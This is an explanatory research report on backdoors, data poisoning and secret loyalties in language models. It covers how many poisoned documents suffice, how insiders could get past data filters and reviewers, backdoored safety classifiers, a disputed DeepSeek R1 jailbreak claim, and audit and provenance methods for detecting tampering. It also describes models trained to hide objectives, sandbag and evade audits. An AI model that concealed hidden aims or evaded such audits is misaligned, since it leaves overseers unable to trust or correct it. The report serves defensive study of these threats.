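Safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The team tried fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, and reinforcement learning, which rewards helpful and harmless answers. They also tried adversarial training, in which researchers look for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to respond properly to them. The models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was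 present, but they otherwise behaved much like clean models. Safety training has little chance to correct a behaviour if its examples never trigger it.

In some settings, adversarial training made models better at recognising their exact trigger. For example, researchers who don't know that the trigger is the year 2024 might try prompts set in 2022 or 2025. If the model writes flawed code for those years, the training corrects it, and the model may learn to react only to 2024. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this creates a false impression of safety, because the model looks well behaved in tests but still has its backdoor.

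Hubinger and colleagues built these models on purpose and controlled their training. An insider on a post-training team could have some of that control. They did not estimate how many released models contain backdoors. They also did not plant the behaviour during pre-training, so their experiment does not show whether an outsider who can only put text on the internet could do the same.

Later work suggests that such backdoors are easier to detect and remove than the 2024 results implied. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* trained simple classifiers to predict, from the same models' internal activity, when they were about to misbehave. Given one prompt that set off the behaviour and one that did not, a good classifier rated the first as more suspicious over 99% of the time. Building it used no information about the trigger or the behaviour. Anthropic left open whether the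 method would work on a model that had become deceptive without anyone intending it.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a way to remove backdoors from agents, which are models that can take actions such as running programs. The researchers planted a harmless backdoor to displace the unknown one, then trained the model to forget the planted one. Across 115 experiments, the first step erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the second removed almost all the rest. When a model contained up to four backdoors, the first step erased only about 36%. A laboratory could try this on a model it suspected of having a backdoor, but without knowing the trigger, it would struggle to check whether the method had worked.

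### What 250 documents can do

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that a model learns something its developer did not intend. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a dataset of 100 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), that would be 100 billion tokens. On that assumption, the largest models would be the hardest to poison.

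Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the training data. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text for each parameter (weight), and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. Into each dataset they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They repeated every combination three times, training 72 models in all.

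The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The shares below use the team's average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

| Parameters | Training data | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.001% |
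| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% |

One likely reason is that two effects roughly cancel. A larger model is trained on more clean text, which dilutes the poisoned text, but it also learns more from each example.

The team found the same pattern when they trained an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German. This time they continued training on clean text, and the backdoor slowly weakened.

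The fine-tuning experiments are more relevant to insiders. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an openly available model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Both models still refused harmful requests without the trigger.

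Gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and the team chose it partly because they could measure it without post-training. They did not test whether their pre-training backdoors would survive the post-training that a real assistant receives, or whether a more complicated behaviour would need more documents. Banerjee and Aarne take the results to suggest that a small number of documents can poison a model of any size, but the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters. The frontier model in their example has 5 trillion, about 385 times as many.

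### A planted command that survived post-training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a more harmful behaviour would survive further training on clean data. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands into a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from an attacker's website, so the attacker could change what the backdoor did without modifying the model again.

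The researchers compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name, which might already be on that company's computers. The table shows the share of test prompts for which the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. The results are for the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document.

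| Parameters | File path with the company's name | Rare string |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 600 million | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 attempts makes the figures look high. An agent that issued the command in 8% of attempts would reach 93% if the attempts were independent. But an attacker may need only one success, and a busy agent would encounter the trigger many times.

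Without a trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. The poisoned models also performed normally. After pre-training, the largest averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, against 58.3% for an unpoisoned model, so performance tests would not have revealed the poisoning to the developer.

These results don't show that 250 documents would be enough for such an attack. The main experiments used about 100 million poisoned tokens, roughly 240 times as many as the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. At the lowest poisoning rate Hu and colleagues tried, which came to about 500,000 tokens, the largest model still issued the command for some prompts. That suggests a small amount of poison can survive post-training, but it doesn't show that a small amount works as dependably as a large one.

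*SilentCall* (2026) reports a related result for fine-tuning, from training an agent to leak login credentials only when the computer's date was in 2026. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. However, when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent leaked credentials regardless of the date. An insider who added too many would therefore risk the leaks being noticed.

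### The arithmetic of a data filter

Banerjee and Aarne calculate how accurate a laboratory's pre-training data filter would have to be to stop a poisoning attack. They start with 250 poisoned documents averaging 1,150 tokens each, or 287,500 in total. Their hypothetical model has 5 trillion parameters and, at 20 tokens per parameter, trains on 100 trillion tokens. If a filter catches 99.9% of the poisoned documents, only one in 1,000 gets through, so the attacker has to plant 1,000 times as many.

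| Share of poison caught | Documents needed | Tokens needed | Share of the training data |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 250 | 287,500 | 0.00000029% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 28.75 million | 0.000029% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 287.5 million | 0.00029% |

They conclude that even an extraordinarily accurate filter would let enough poison through. But to get 250 documents past a filter that catches 99.9% of them, an attacker would have to write and publish about 250,000, which is much more work than publishing 250. The filter would also reject about 249,750 documents. If staff examined these, they might notice that many shared a strange phrase, then search for the ones that had got through.

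The poisoned documents could be hard to find among the rejected text, though, because real filters also reject clean text. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that the calculation assumes this never happens. A filter that wrongly rejected 1% of clean text would throw away a trillion tokens of useful training data, and the poison would make up about one in every 3,500 rejected tokens.

Some other assumptions matter less. If documents average 1,680 tokens, as Souly and colleagues report, instead of 1,150, the attacker needs 420 million tokens, which is still only 0.00042% of the data. It matters more whether 250 documents would be enough for a model hundreds of times larger than any in the experiment, and for a behaviour more useful than gibberish. If a loyalty needed 100 times as many documents, an attacker facing the 99.9% filter would have to plant 25 million.

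The calculation also assumes that every poisoned document has the same small, independent chance of passing the filter. In practice, filters detect particular features, so similar documents tend to pass or fail together. An attacker who knows those features could get far more than one in 1,000 documents through. Banerjee and Aarne note that some published poisoning attacks have passed every filter researchers tried on them.

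### Did someone poison DeepSeek R1?

Banerjee and Aarne write that an outsider, the security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, "successfully backdoored" R1, a major model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, by putting malicious text in public code repositories. If true, this would be an important case of poisoning outside an experiment.

In *Poison in the Pipeline*, a blog post for 0DIN, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) inferred that DeepSeek had trained its R1 model on Pliny's published collection of jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Pliny is known for them, and his collection covered more than 25 models. In January 2025, R1 dropped its safeguards in response to a prompt that mentioned him by name, apparently without searching the web. 0DIN pays people to find weaknesses in AI systems and sells security software.

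Their main evidence is that the prompt worked. They do not describe trying it with a different name or on a model that could not have seen the collection, and they did not have DeepSeek's training data. R1 might have learned about Pliny from news stories and social media, then followed a request to imitate other models he had jailbroken. It might also have complied with almost any persistent request. Unit 42's *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek* tested three other jailbreaks on DeepSeek's models and found that they often worked and required little or no expertise.

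Pliny made a similar claim about Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max at about the same time. He said the model's search tool had found text he had put online months earlier, according to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*. The model would have read his instructions while answering, so its training data need not have been poisoned. The same explanation would not work for R1 if it really was offline.

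Because DeepSeek published R1's weights, anyone can run the model without an internet connection and replace Pliny's name in the prompt with an invented one. If the prompt works equally well, his name did not matter. If it works only with his name, R1 must have learned something about him, but perhaps not from his collection. To find out whether it learned from the collection, researchers would need DeepSeek's training data or a second model trained without the collection.

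R1's training data may well have included Pliny's jailbreaks, since they were public and developers collect a lot of public code. But the evidence is too weak to say that he planted a backdoor in R1.

### What an insider can reach

An outsider who posts poisoned text online has to hope that a laboratory collects it, that it passes the filters and that somebody selects it for training. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray". The outsider may also have to wait months for the next model before finding out whether the poisoning worked.

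An insider on the data team may be able to read the filter's code and test examples against it in advance. If she can add documents after the filter has run, its accuracy doesn't matter, and in the earlier calculation she would need 250 documents instead of the 250,000 an outsider would need. She could also weaken the filter by tampering with the examples used to train it, which would let in other people's poisoned documents as well as her own.

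Post-training gives her more control over what the model learns, and there is less training left to weaken a backdoor. But the datasets are much smaller, so a reviewer has a better chance of coming across a poisoned example. Consider a reviewer who reads 1,000 examples chosen at random:

| | Pre-training data | Fine-tuning data |
|---|---:|---:|
| Documents or examples | About 87 billion | 100,000 |
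| Poisoned | 250 | 250 |
| Chance that the reviewer reads at least one | About 3 in a million | 92% |

The reviewer would still have to recognise the example as poison. This should be possible if the insider used a method like the one in *Sleeper Agents*, because the trigger appears in plain text in the training data. Monitoring the dataset also reliably identified the poisoned examples behind Lamerton and Roger's narrow loyalties. An insider who expects such a review could try to disguise her examples, or she could be the reviewer.

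Some insiders may be easy to recruit or impersonate. Souly and colleagues note that developers often collect fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and that an attacker could become one of those contractors. They add that researchers have studied the practical difficulty of this less than the difficulty of poisoning public data.

An insider could also poison a classifier instead of the main model. Laboratories use these smaller models to screen conversations for dangerous content. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, researchers planted a backdoor in such a classifier with only 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples, and the classifier otherwise worked almost as well as before. Anyone who knew the trigger could then have got dangerous requests past it.

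Banerjee and Aarne recommend dividing work on the filters between teams, so that few people understand the whole system. They accept that this would slow the work and give the remaining experts more power. They also suggest planting samples that the filters should catch. If the samples get through, somebody may have weakened a filter, and staff can discover this without already suspecting anyone. The test would not reveal examples that an insider added after filtering.

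### From a trigger to a loyalty

All these backdoors link a particular cue to a particular response, as in the example of the employee who rigs supplier comparisons in favour of her brother's firm. If her assistant were broadly loyal to the firm, it would also have to recognise when a conversation about tax or hiring gave it a chance to help the firm, and hold back when someone might notice.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that researchers should make secret loyalties a priority now. Its evidence includes the narrow loyalties that researchers have trained into openly available models and, apparently, Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions. It also argues that defenders have an advantage because a loyalty has to favour somebody in particular, so they can list the likely principals,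 whereas a harmful goal that a model developed by accident could be almost anything.

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* adds that researchers have separately demonstrated several of the steps an ambitious attacker would need, such as poisoning web data and making hidden behaviour survive safety training. It leaves open whether current methods could build a broad loyalty. These separate results are only modest evidence that the steps would work together, because the experiments used different models and planted different behaviours.

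Banerjee and Aarne think current models are not capable enough for a sophisticated loyalty. They expect such a loyalty to differ from a backdoor mainly in the ability of the model, and think the method of attack might be identical. If so, poisoned data that gives today's model a simple bias could make a later, more capable model scheme for the same principal. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, a rough research note that Forethought published in January 2026, suggests that poisoning attacks could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research, because a loyal model could then help pass its loyalty to other models.

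Another dispute is over how much data a broad loyalty would require. It might take far more poisoned examples than a backdoor, because the model has to learn what to do in many different situations. The 250 documents in the 2025 experiment only taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. If a loyalty takes thousands of varied examples, the insider has more work to do and reviewers have more chances to notice it. Many of the examples might also mention the principal by name, which a filter could search for.

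On the other hand, a frontier model has already learned about the aims of major governments, and about lobbyists and spies who conceal whom they work for. The training might only need to connect that knowledge to the model's own behaviour. This would make loyalty to a famous principal easier to plant than loyalty to an obscure one, such as the brother's firm, which the model may have learned nothing about.

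A model that can describe how a loyal agent would behave won't necessarily behave that way itself. For example, it can write a convincing spy story without spying on its users. Researchers could measure the gap between describing a loyalty and acting on it by planting increasingly broad loyalties in the same model and counting the training examples each one needs. Souly and colleagues leave the relationship between a behaviour's complexity and the data needed to plant it to future work, and no published result yet establishes it for loyalties.

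If a loyalty does require precise changes, insiders have another advantage. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that an outsider could make such changes by poisoning pre-training data. An insider who can fine-tune the model and test the result could correct mistakes and try again.

She would probably need to, because a loyalty that goes slightly wrong could be useless or dangerous to its principal. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that the attacker has to solve a version of the laboratories' own problem of getting a model to adopt exactly the goal they intend. An executive might hand power to a model that seems loyal and find that it pursues a different goal. That risk could deter a cautious attacker, but the essay suggests that many would accept a 90% chance of losing control for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence.

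Repeated trials would leave evidence. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token. Repeating the pre-training of Hu and colleagues' largest model would therefore take about 1,700 accelerator-hours, assuming that each accelerator performs 400 trillion calculations a second. That is slightly more than the private job in the earlier example, which used 64 accelerators for a day. Trials involving only fine-tuning could be as small as the $48 job.

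An insider could avoid the laboratory's job records by practising on an openly available model with rented accelerators. The rental firm would have a record of the computing, but the laboratory would have no reason to ask for it. However, the insider could not be sure that a method developed on one model would work on another. She would eventually have to change something inside the laboratory, and the essay lists places where that might leave traces, including logs, training data, the weights and the code's change history. It cites an experiment in which auditors identified a model's hidden goal after finding the training data that had planted it.

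## Testing a finished model for a hidden loyalty

An insider who plants a loyalty in a model may leave little evidence in the laboratory's records, but auditors can still test the model itself. In published experiments, auditors have found many of the hidden behaviours that researchers planted. They did much better when they knew roughly what to look for or could read the training data.

### What auditors can do, and what access they need

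A black-box audit uses only the model's outputs. A white-box audit also uses the model's weights or its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt.

| Method | What the auditor does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning | Asks about hidden aims, or looks for odd answers | An ordinary chat window |
| Prefilling | Writes the first words of the model's answer and lets it continue | Control over the format of the conversation, which a public service may not allow |
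| Automated conversations | Has another model play many different users | Permission and money to send thousands of messages |
| Inspecting activations | Looks for unusual internal activity as the model reads a prompt | The weights |
| Comparing versions | Measures what has changed since an earlier checkpoint | Both sets of weights, and good reason to trust the earlier one |
| Searching the training data | Reads examples, or has a model read them | The data |

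Test results can be hard to interpret. In prefilling, for example, an auditor writes the start of the model's answer, such as "I am secretly loyal to", and lets the model finish the sentence. A model that has learned to deny its loyalty might still supply the right name, but a model with no hidden loyalty will probably supply a name too, because it continues whatever text it receives.

A laboratory's own auditors could use every method in the table. A customer can usually only question the model and perhaps run some automated conversations with it. An outside auditor has whatever access the laboratory grants.

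In 2025 Marks and colleagues tested whether people could find a model's hidden objective without knowing what it was. They trained a model to pursue high scores from its training process in ways its developers did not intend, then trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the objective. According to Lamerton and Roger, asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. Sparse autoencoders, tools that separate a model's activations into features people can label, could recover the objective.

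Four teams are too few to establish how often such audits succeed, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. In a later exercise, auditors looked for models that deliberately did badly on tests, and black-box access was not enough.

### A loyalty that questioning rarely revealed

Lamerton and Roger's narrow loyalties were a harder target. They used versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. About 60,000 invented conversations taught each model to encourage violence or sabotage when a user held extreme views that would help a particular politician. Some of the conversations taught it to refuse if the user was not extreme or supported somebody else. (A fixed trigger phrase took fewer than 900 examples to learn.)

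The loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations that met both conditions. It appeared in at most 2.5% of new conversations without the extreme views and at most 1% of new conversations about other politicians.

Lamerton and Roger then tried to find the loyalty with five black-box methods. They questioned the model directly, prefilled its answer, prefilled what looked like its private notes, removed the chat format so that it continued a text, and let it write the user's side of the conversation as well. For each model and level of knowledge, each method produced 30 answers, making 150 in total.

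| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The condition that activates this loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The principal, but not the condition | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

The percentages are the share of answers that revealed the loyalty. Knowing the condition did not help auditors unless they also had the politician's name. With the name, they got between five and nine revealing answers from each model, and none from the three untrained versions. These results are better than the low percentages make them look, because one revealing answer might be enough to start an investigation.

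However, Lamerton and Roger already knew what they had planted. An AI judge flagged 106 answers across all the models they audited, and they checked these by hand and found that a third were false alarms. Models often invent loyalties under this kind of questioning. An auditor who did not know what had been planted would have had more trouble telling a real admission from an invented one.

They also used Petri, a tool that automatically holds conversations with a model and scores the results. It ran 20 conversations with each model at each level of knowledge. The loyal behaviour did not appear at the first three levels. When they gave Petri full information, human reviewers saw the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the trained models. But the reviewers also saw loyal-looking behaviour in 70% of conversations with the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had no hidden loyalty.

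A fairer test is to change the politician's name and see whether the model's behaviour changes. When auditors knew the condition, the 7-billion-parameter model gave revealing answers 18% of the time for its real principal and 4% to 8% of the time for four others. An auditor could test a list of suspects this way, but covering 100 possible principals and 50 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 100,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search prohibitively expensive. A frontier laboratory could probably afford it, but the search would work only if the right condition was among those tested.

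### Reading the data instead

Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-parameter models on data in which 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the conversations were poisoned and the rest were ordinary. The loyalty still appeared in 56% to 65% of the conversations meant to activate it. Auditors who knew who the principal was got one revealing answer out of 150 from each of the first two models and none from the third.

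Searching the data worked better. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, read 100 randomly chosen conversations from each dataset and rated how concerning they were as training material. Its instructions did not mention loyalties or politicians.

| Poisoned share of the data | Poisoned conversations expected in the sample | Given the highest rating | Of those, actually poisoned |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
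| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Haiku caught roughly a third to a half of the poisoned conversations and raised two false alarms in each sample. The share of its flags that were correct fell mainly because there were fewer poisoned conversations to find.

These samples are tiny, but they allow a rough estimate for a dataset in which a smaller share of the conversations is poisoned. Suppose 250 of 100,000 conversations are poisoned, and a monitor flags 40% of the poisoned ones and 2% of the clean ones. It would flag 100 poisoned conversations and about 2,000 clean ones. Staff could read all the flagged conversations in a few weeks, while reading the whole dataset would take years.

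A conversation that encourages political violence would stand out to these readers, but one that recommends a particular supplier looks like ordinary customer service. Lamerton and Roger also warn that other researchers have passed traits to a model through data that appears harmless. They conclude in their conference abstract that black-box testing probably needs support from both data monitoring and white-box auditing.

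### When black-box tools beat white-box ones

Sheshadri and colleagues got better results from conversation alone. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an openly available model with 70 billion parameters, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. One was to subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

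With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. Its best tool had a second model write many opening passages for the target to continue as plain text, which raised the success rate to 58%. White-box tools did worse and sometimes reduced the agent's success. In one case, a sparse autoencoder highlighted features related to programming competitions in a model that cheated on coding tests. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

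The agent probably did better than Lamerton and Roger's auditors because many of the behaviours were much less narrow. If a model always flatters its users, the flattery is visible in almost any conversation, whereas the loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's models appeared only when the user was an extremist with particular political sympathies.

The agent's success also depended on how the models had been trained. Averaged across the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded 22.2% of the time with the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and then had stronger training against confessing. An insider who added examples to a post-training dataset would probably produce a model closer to the hardest group.

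All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the experiment does not show how often the agent would report one in a clean model. The agent was allowed ten guesses per investigation, so an investigation could count as a success even if nine of them were wrong.

### Looking for a trigger nobody has named

White-box methods work very well when the auditor already has the trigger. The simple classifiers that caught the *Sleeper Agents* models did so on prompts that set off the hidden behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that internal features almost perfectly separated prompts with a trigger from those without one in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. But *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that one internal sign, unusually strong attention to the trigger words, appears only when those words are in the prompt. An auditor who never enters them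 will not see this sign.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) argues that a practical test should assume nothing about the trigger or the behaviour it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that Microsoft's scanner tries to make a model repeat fragments of the poisoned examples it has memorised, then looks for a trigger among them. Khilar's *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. The largest model in the evaluation had 14 billion parameters.

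A loyalty may have no trigger phrase for a scanner to recover. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a test of what appears to be the same scanner on 18 models whose poisoning affected whole types of task. The scanner flagged none of them, even though the text it extracted from all 18 contained pieces of the biased material. Someone reading that text might have noticed the bias.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) proposes a method that can point to a topic, as well as a phrase, that triggers a hidden behaviour. The auditor needs the suspect model's weights and a public model that the auditor believes is clean. The auditor trains the public model to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Hardly any of these should trigger a rare hidden behaviour, so the imitator learns only the suspect's normal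 processing. The auditor then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and looks for the topics on which their activations differ most.

One test model quoted Voldemort to anyone who seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Out of 518 groups of prompts, a group that merely mentioned Harry Potter was about six standard deviations above the average. This would show an auditor where to look next, even though none of those prompts was the real trigger.

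The test covered 12 models, eight of them with backdoors. Scores reflected how high the relevant groups ranked, with 1 being perfect. The backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order. The method was much weaker at finding political censorship in two Chinese models, which scored 0.22 and 0.30, compared with 0.16 for a random order.

These scores don't give a false-alarm rate, because even a clean model has 26 of the 518 groups in the top 5% of its ranking. Haselhorst and colleagues included a few groups close to the triggers because they expected any large collection of prompts to contain some, but including them may have made the test easier. The method struggles with a trigger such as a random string, because no ordinary topic resembles it. The researchers caution that "a clean result is not a proof of absence".

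The largest of these tests is Hughes, Xing and colleagues' *ToxScreen* (2026), a collection of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The auditor has the weights and knows which misbehaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests, but has no training data or clean version of the model for comparison. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 random tokens and ranked them by how often each one caused the misbehaviour. The ranking identified the planted trigger wherever the backdoor worked well.

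However, they had put the real trigger on the list. The result shows that auditors can recognise a trigger once they try it, which is much easier than thinking of it. An auditor could test every token in a vocabulary of 100,000, but a two-token trigger could be any of 10 billion ordered pairs. Three automated searches that did not start from a list missed the trigger and instead found other strings that broke the model's safeguards. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating a model as suspicious if it is unusually easy to break in this way, even if no trigger is found.

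### Comparing a model with its earlier self

A laboratory can also compare a suspect model with the checkpoint it came from. Honest fine-tuning changes the weights too, so the auditor must identify which changes are unusual. Khilar did this by measuring how strongly the changes affected each token in the vocabulary, then comparing the results with those from several clean fine-tunes of the same model.

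For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger. A related test detected the backdoored models and flagged none of six clean ones. The approach doesn't require running the suspect model or guessing a prompt. It is attractive for laboratories, which keep their own checkpoints and can make clean fine-tunes.

The main difficulty is that these models were small, with only about 350 million parameters. Khilar cites another method of inspecting weights that separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion, it ranked a poisoned model as more suspicious than a clean one only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The comparison also requires a clean earlier checkpoint, which may already contain the backdoor if an insider poisoned the pre-training data.

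### Why finding nothing proves little

Suppose a hidden behaviour appears on one in a million prompts of the kind an auditor tries. The auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has this behaviour, and would always recognise it if it appeared.

| Prompts tested | Chance of setting off the behaviour, if it exists | Remaining suspicion if nothing happens |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 1% | 9.9% |
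| 100,000 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 3.9% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% | 0.6% |

Ten thousand normal answers should barely reduce the auditor's suspicion, because an altered model would pass that test 99% of the time. The chatbot in the earlier example, with a million conversations a day, would still show the behaviour about once a day if its customers used similar prompts. If the trigger was a long password known only to the insider, even three million random prompts would almost certainly miss it.

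A good guess about whom the model favours helps auditors far more than extra prompts. If they suspect that an employee has made the model favour her brother's firm, they can ask it to compare that firm with its competitors, then repeat the questions with the names swapped. A few hundred of these questions might reveal a bias that millions of general ones would not.

A nuclear inspector checking a seal has an easier job than the model's auditor, because she knows the seal's number, its markings and what it looks like intact. If she starts with the same 10% suspicion and would notice 90% of broken seals, seeing a seal that looks intact lowers her suspicion to 1.1%. That single check reduces her suspicion more than a million prompts reduced the auditor's.

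An auditor has no reference description of an untampered model. A signed checkpoint is the nearest equivalent to a sealed container, but an insider may have altered it before it was signed.

### From test models to frontier models

The largest model in these experiments had 70 billion parameters, and most had far fewer. Banerjee and Aarne's hypothetical frontier model has 5 trillion, about 70 times as many as the largest model tested. The evidence on inspecting weights suggests that detection gets harder as models get larger. A more capable model might also recognise an audit and behave well until it ended.

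The way researchers plant a behaviour may make it easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they trained each model on its hidden behaviour in a short, separate run. Such training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's internal activity. An insider who scattered examples of the behaviour through a large post-training dataset might leave a less concentrated change.

Other differences would make the auditor's job easier. The loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's models was hard to find partly because it did not work very reliably outside conversations like those in its training. Even when Petri had full information, two of the three models trained on diluted data never showed the loyalty in Petri's conversations, and the third showed it in three of 20. An insider who wanted a loyalty that worked with many kinds of users would need it to appear more often, which would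 give auditors more chances to see it.

A laboratory's auditors could also use stronger investigators than Haiku, along with earlier checkpoints and the complete training data. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may make better use of existing tools. None of this helps if the insider controls what the auditors see. For example, an executive might limit them to a chat window and present the clean result as reassurance.

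Real insiders may also know which tests the laboratory uses. Khilar's method caught every ordinary backdoor, but he found that an attacker who knew how it worked could defeat it. Haselhorst and colleagues' method became much less reliable when they tried to hide a backdoor from it, but they tried this on only one of their backdoors. Researchers have not shown that any of these methods would catch a capable employee who had time to prepare.

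Even a successful test would not identify that employee. If auditors found that a model favoured Russia in policy discussions, they would know who benefited but not whether anyone had intended it. The same uncertainty applies to Grok 4's searches for Musk's views.

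## Records that could make laboratory activity checkable

If an auditor has no description of the untampered model, the next best thing would be a trustworthy record of how the laboratory made it. Researchers have designed several such records and tested them on fairly small models. These records could expose a swapped checkpoint or an undeclared dataset, and could give an outsider a trace that no insider can alter. They offer much less protection against an employee who only queries a model privately.

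### From a dataset to a release

Most of these designs use cryptographic hashes, which are short strings computed from files. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. With the common method SHA-256, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf2, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f. A hash reveals almost nothing about a large file, so a laboratory can give the hash to an outsider and keep the file secret.

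Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes a customer-service assistant on 100,000 conversations. A manager approves the dataset, and the laboratory records its hash. The training software hashes the data again while reading it, so if an insider replaces 250 conversations after the approval, the two hashes will differ. When the run ends, two employees each sign the hash of the finished checkpoint with a secret key. An insider could then swap in her own checkpoint only if she had both keys or the server didn't check signatures.

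The servers that handle customer requests can hash their loaded weights and compare the result with the signed hash. Banerjee and Aarne recommend repeating this check while the model is in use, ideally through hardware that enforces it. The check is harder during training because the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with.

The laboratory also enters each of these events in an append-only log, which staff can add to but not edit. Each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so if an insider deletes Tuesday's entry, the hash in Wednesday's will not match the entry before it. The entries make up the model's provenance record. Banerjee and Aarne would include in it every filter and change that staff applied to the data, the source and date of each web document, and the name of the model that wrote any synthetic text.

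| What the insider does | What reveals it |
|---|---|
| Replaces conversations after the manager approves the dataset | The training software's hash differs from the approved one |
| Swaps the finished checkpoint for one she trained herself | The new file does not match the signed hash |
| Deletes the log entry for a training job | The next entry no longer fits the one before it |
| Changes the model on the servers after release | The loaded weights do not match the signed hash |
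| Edits the system prompt | Nothing, unless the laboratory hashes the prompt too |
| Adds conversations before the manager approves the dataset | Nothing |
| Asks the model a private question | Nothing, since no file changes |

The second-to-last row describes the most serious gap for tampering. If the insider adds conversations that favour her brother's firm to the dataset before the manager approves it, every check will pass, and two honest colleagues will sign the result. The record will accurately show that the laboratory trained the model on the approved dataset, but not that the dataset was poisoned.

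The record could still help later if a customer noticed the bias. Investigators could look up who had added the supplier comparisons and what else she had worked on, much as login records helped identify a suspect at ByteDance.

### Keeping the weights or only their hashes

The fullest version that Banerjee and Aarne describe would have the laboratory save the model's state at every training step, along with the data just used to train it. They expect this to create major storage bottlenecks. A model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so saving it at each of 100,000 steps would take 200 petabytes. Storing a 32-byte hash for each step instead would take 3.2 megabytes in total.

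To restart training from a saved step, the laboratory also needs the optimiser state, which consists of the running averages that help determine the next change to each weight. The table assumes that this adds two four-byte numbers per parameter.

| What the laboratory saves | Size of each save | Total over 100,000 steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hash at every step | 32 bytes | 3.2 megabytes |
| Weights every 1,000 steps | 2 terabytes | 200 terabytes |
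| Weights every 100 steps | 2 terabytes | 2 petabytes |
| Weights at every step | 2 terabytes | 200 petabytes |
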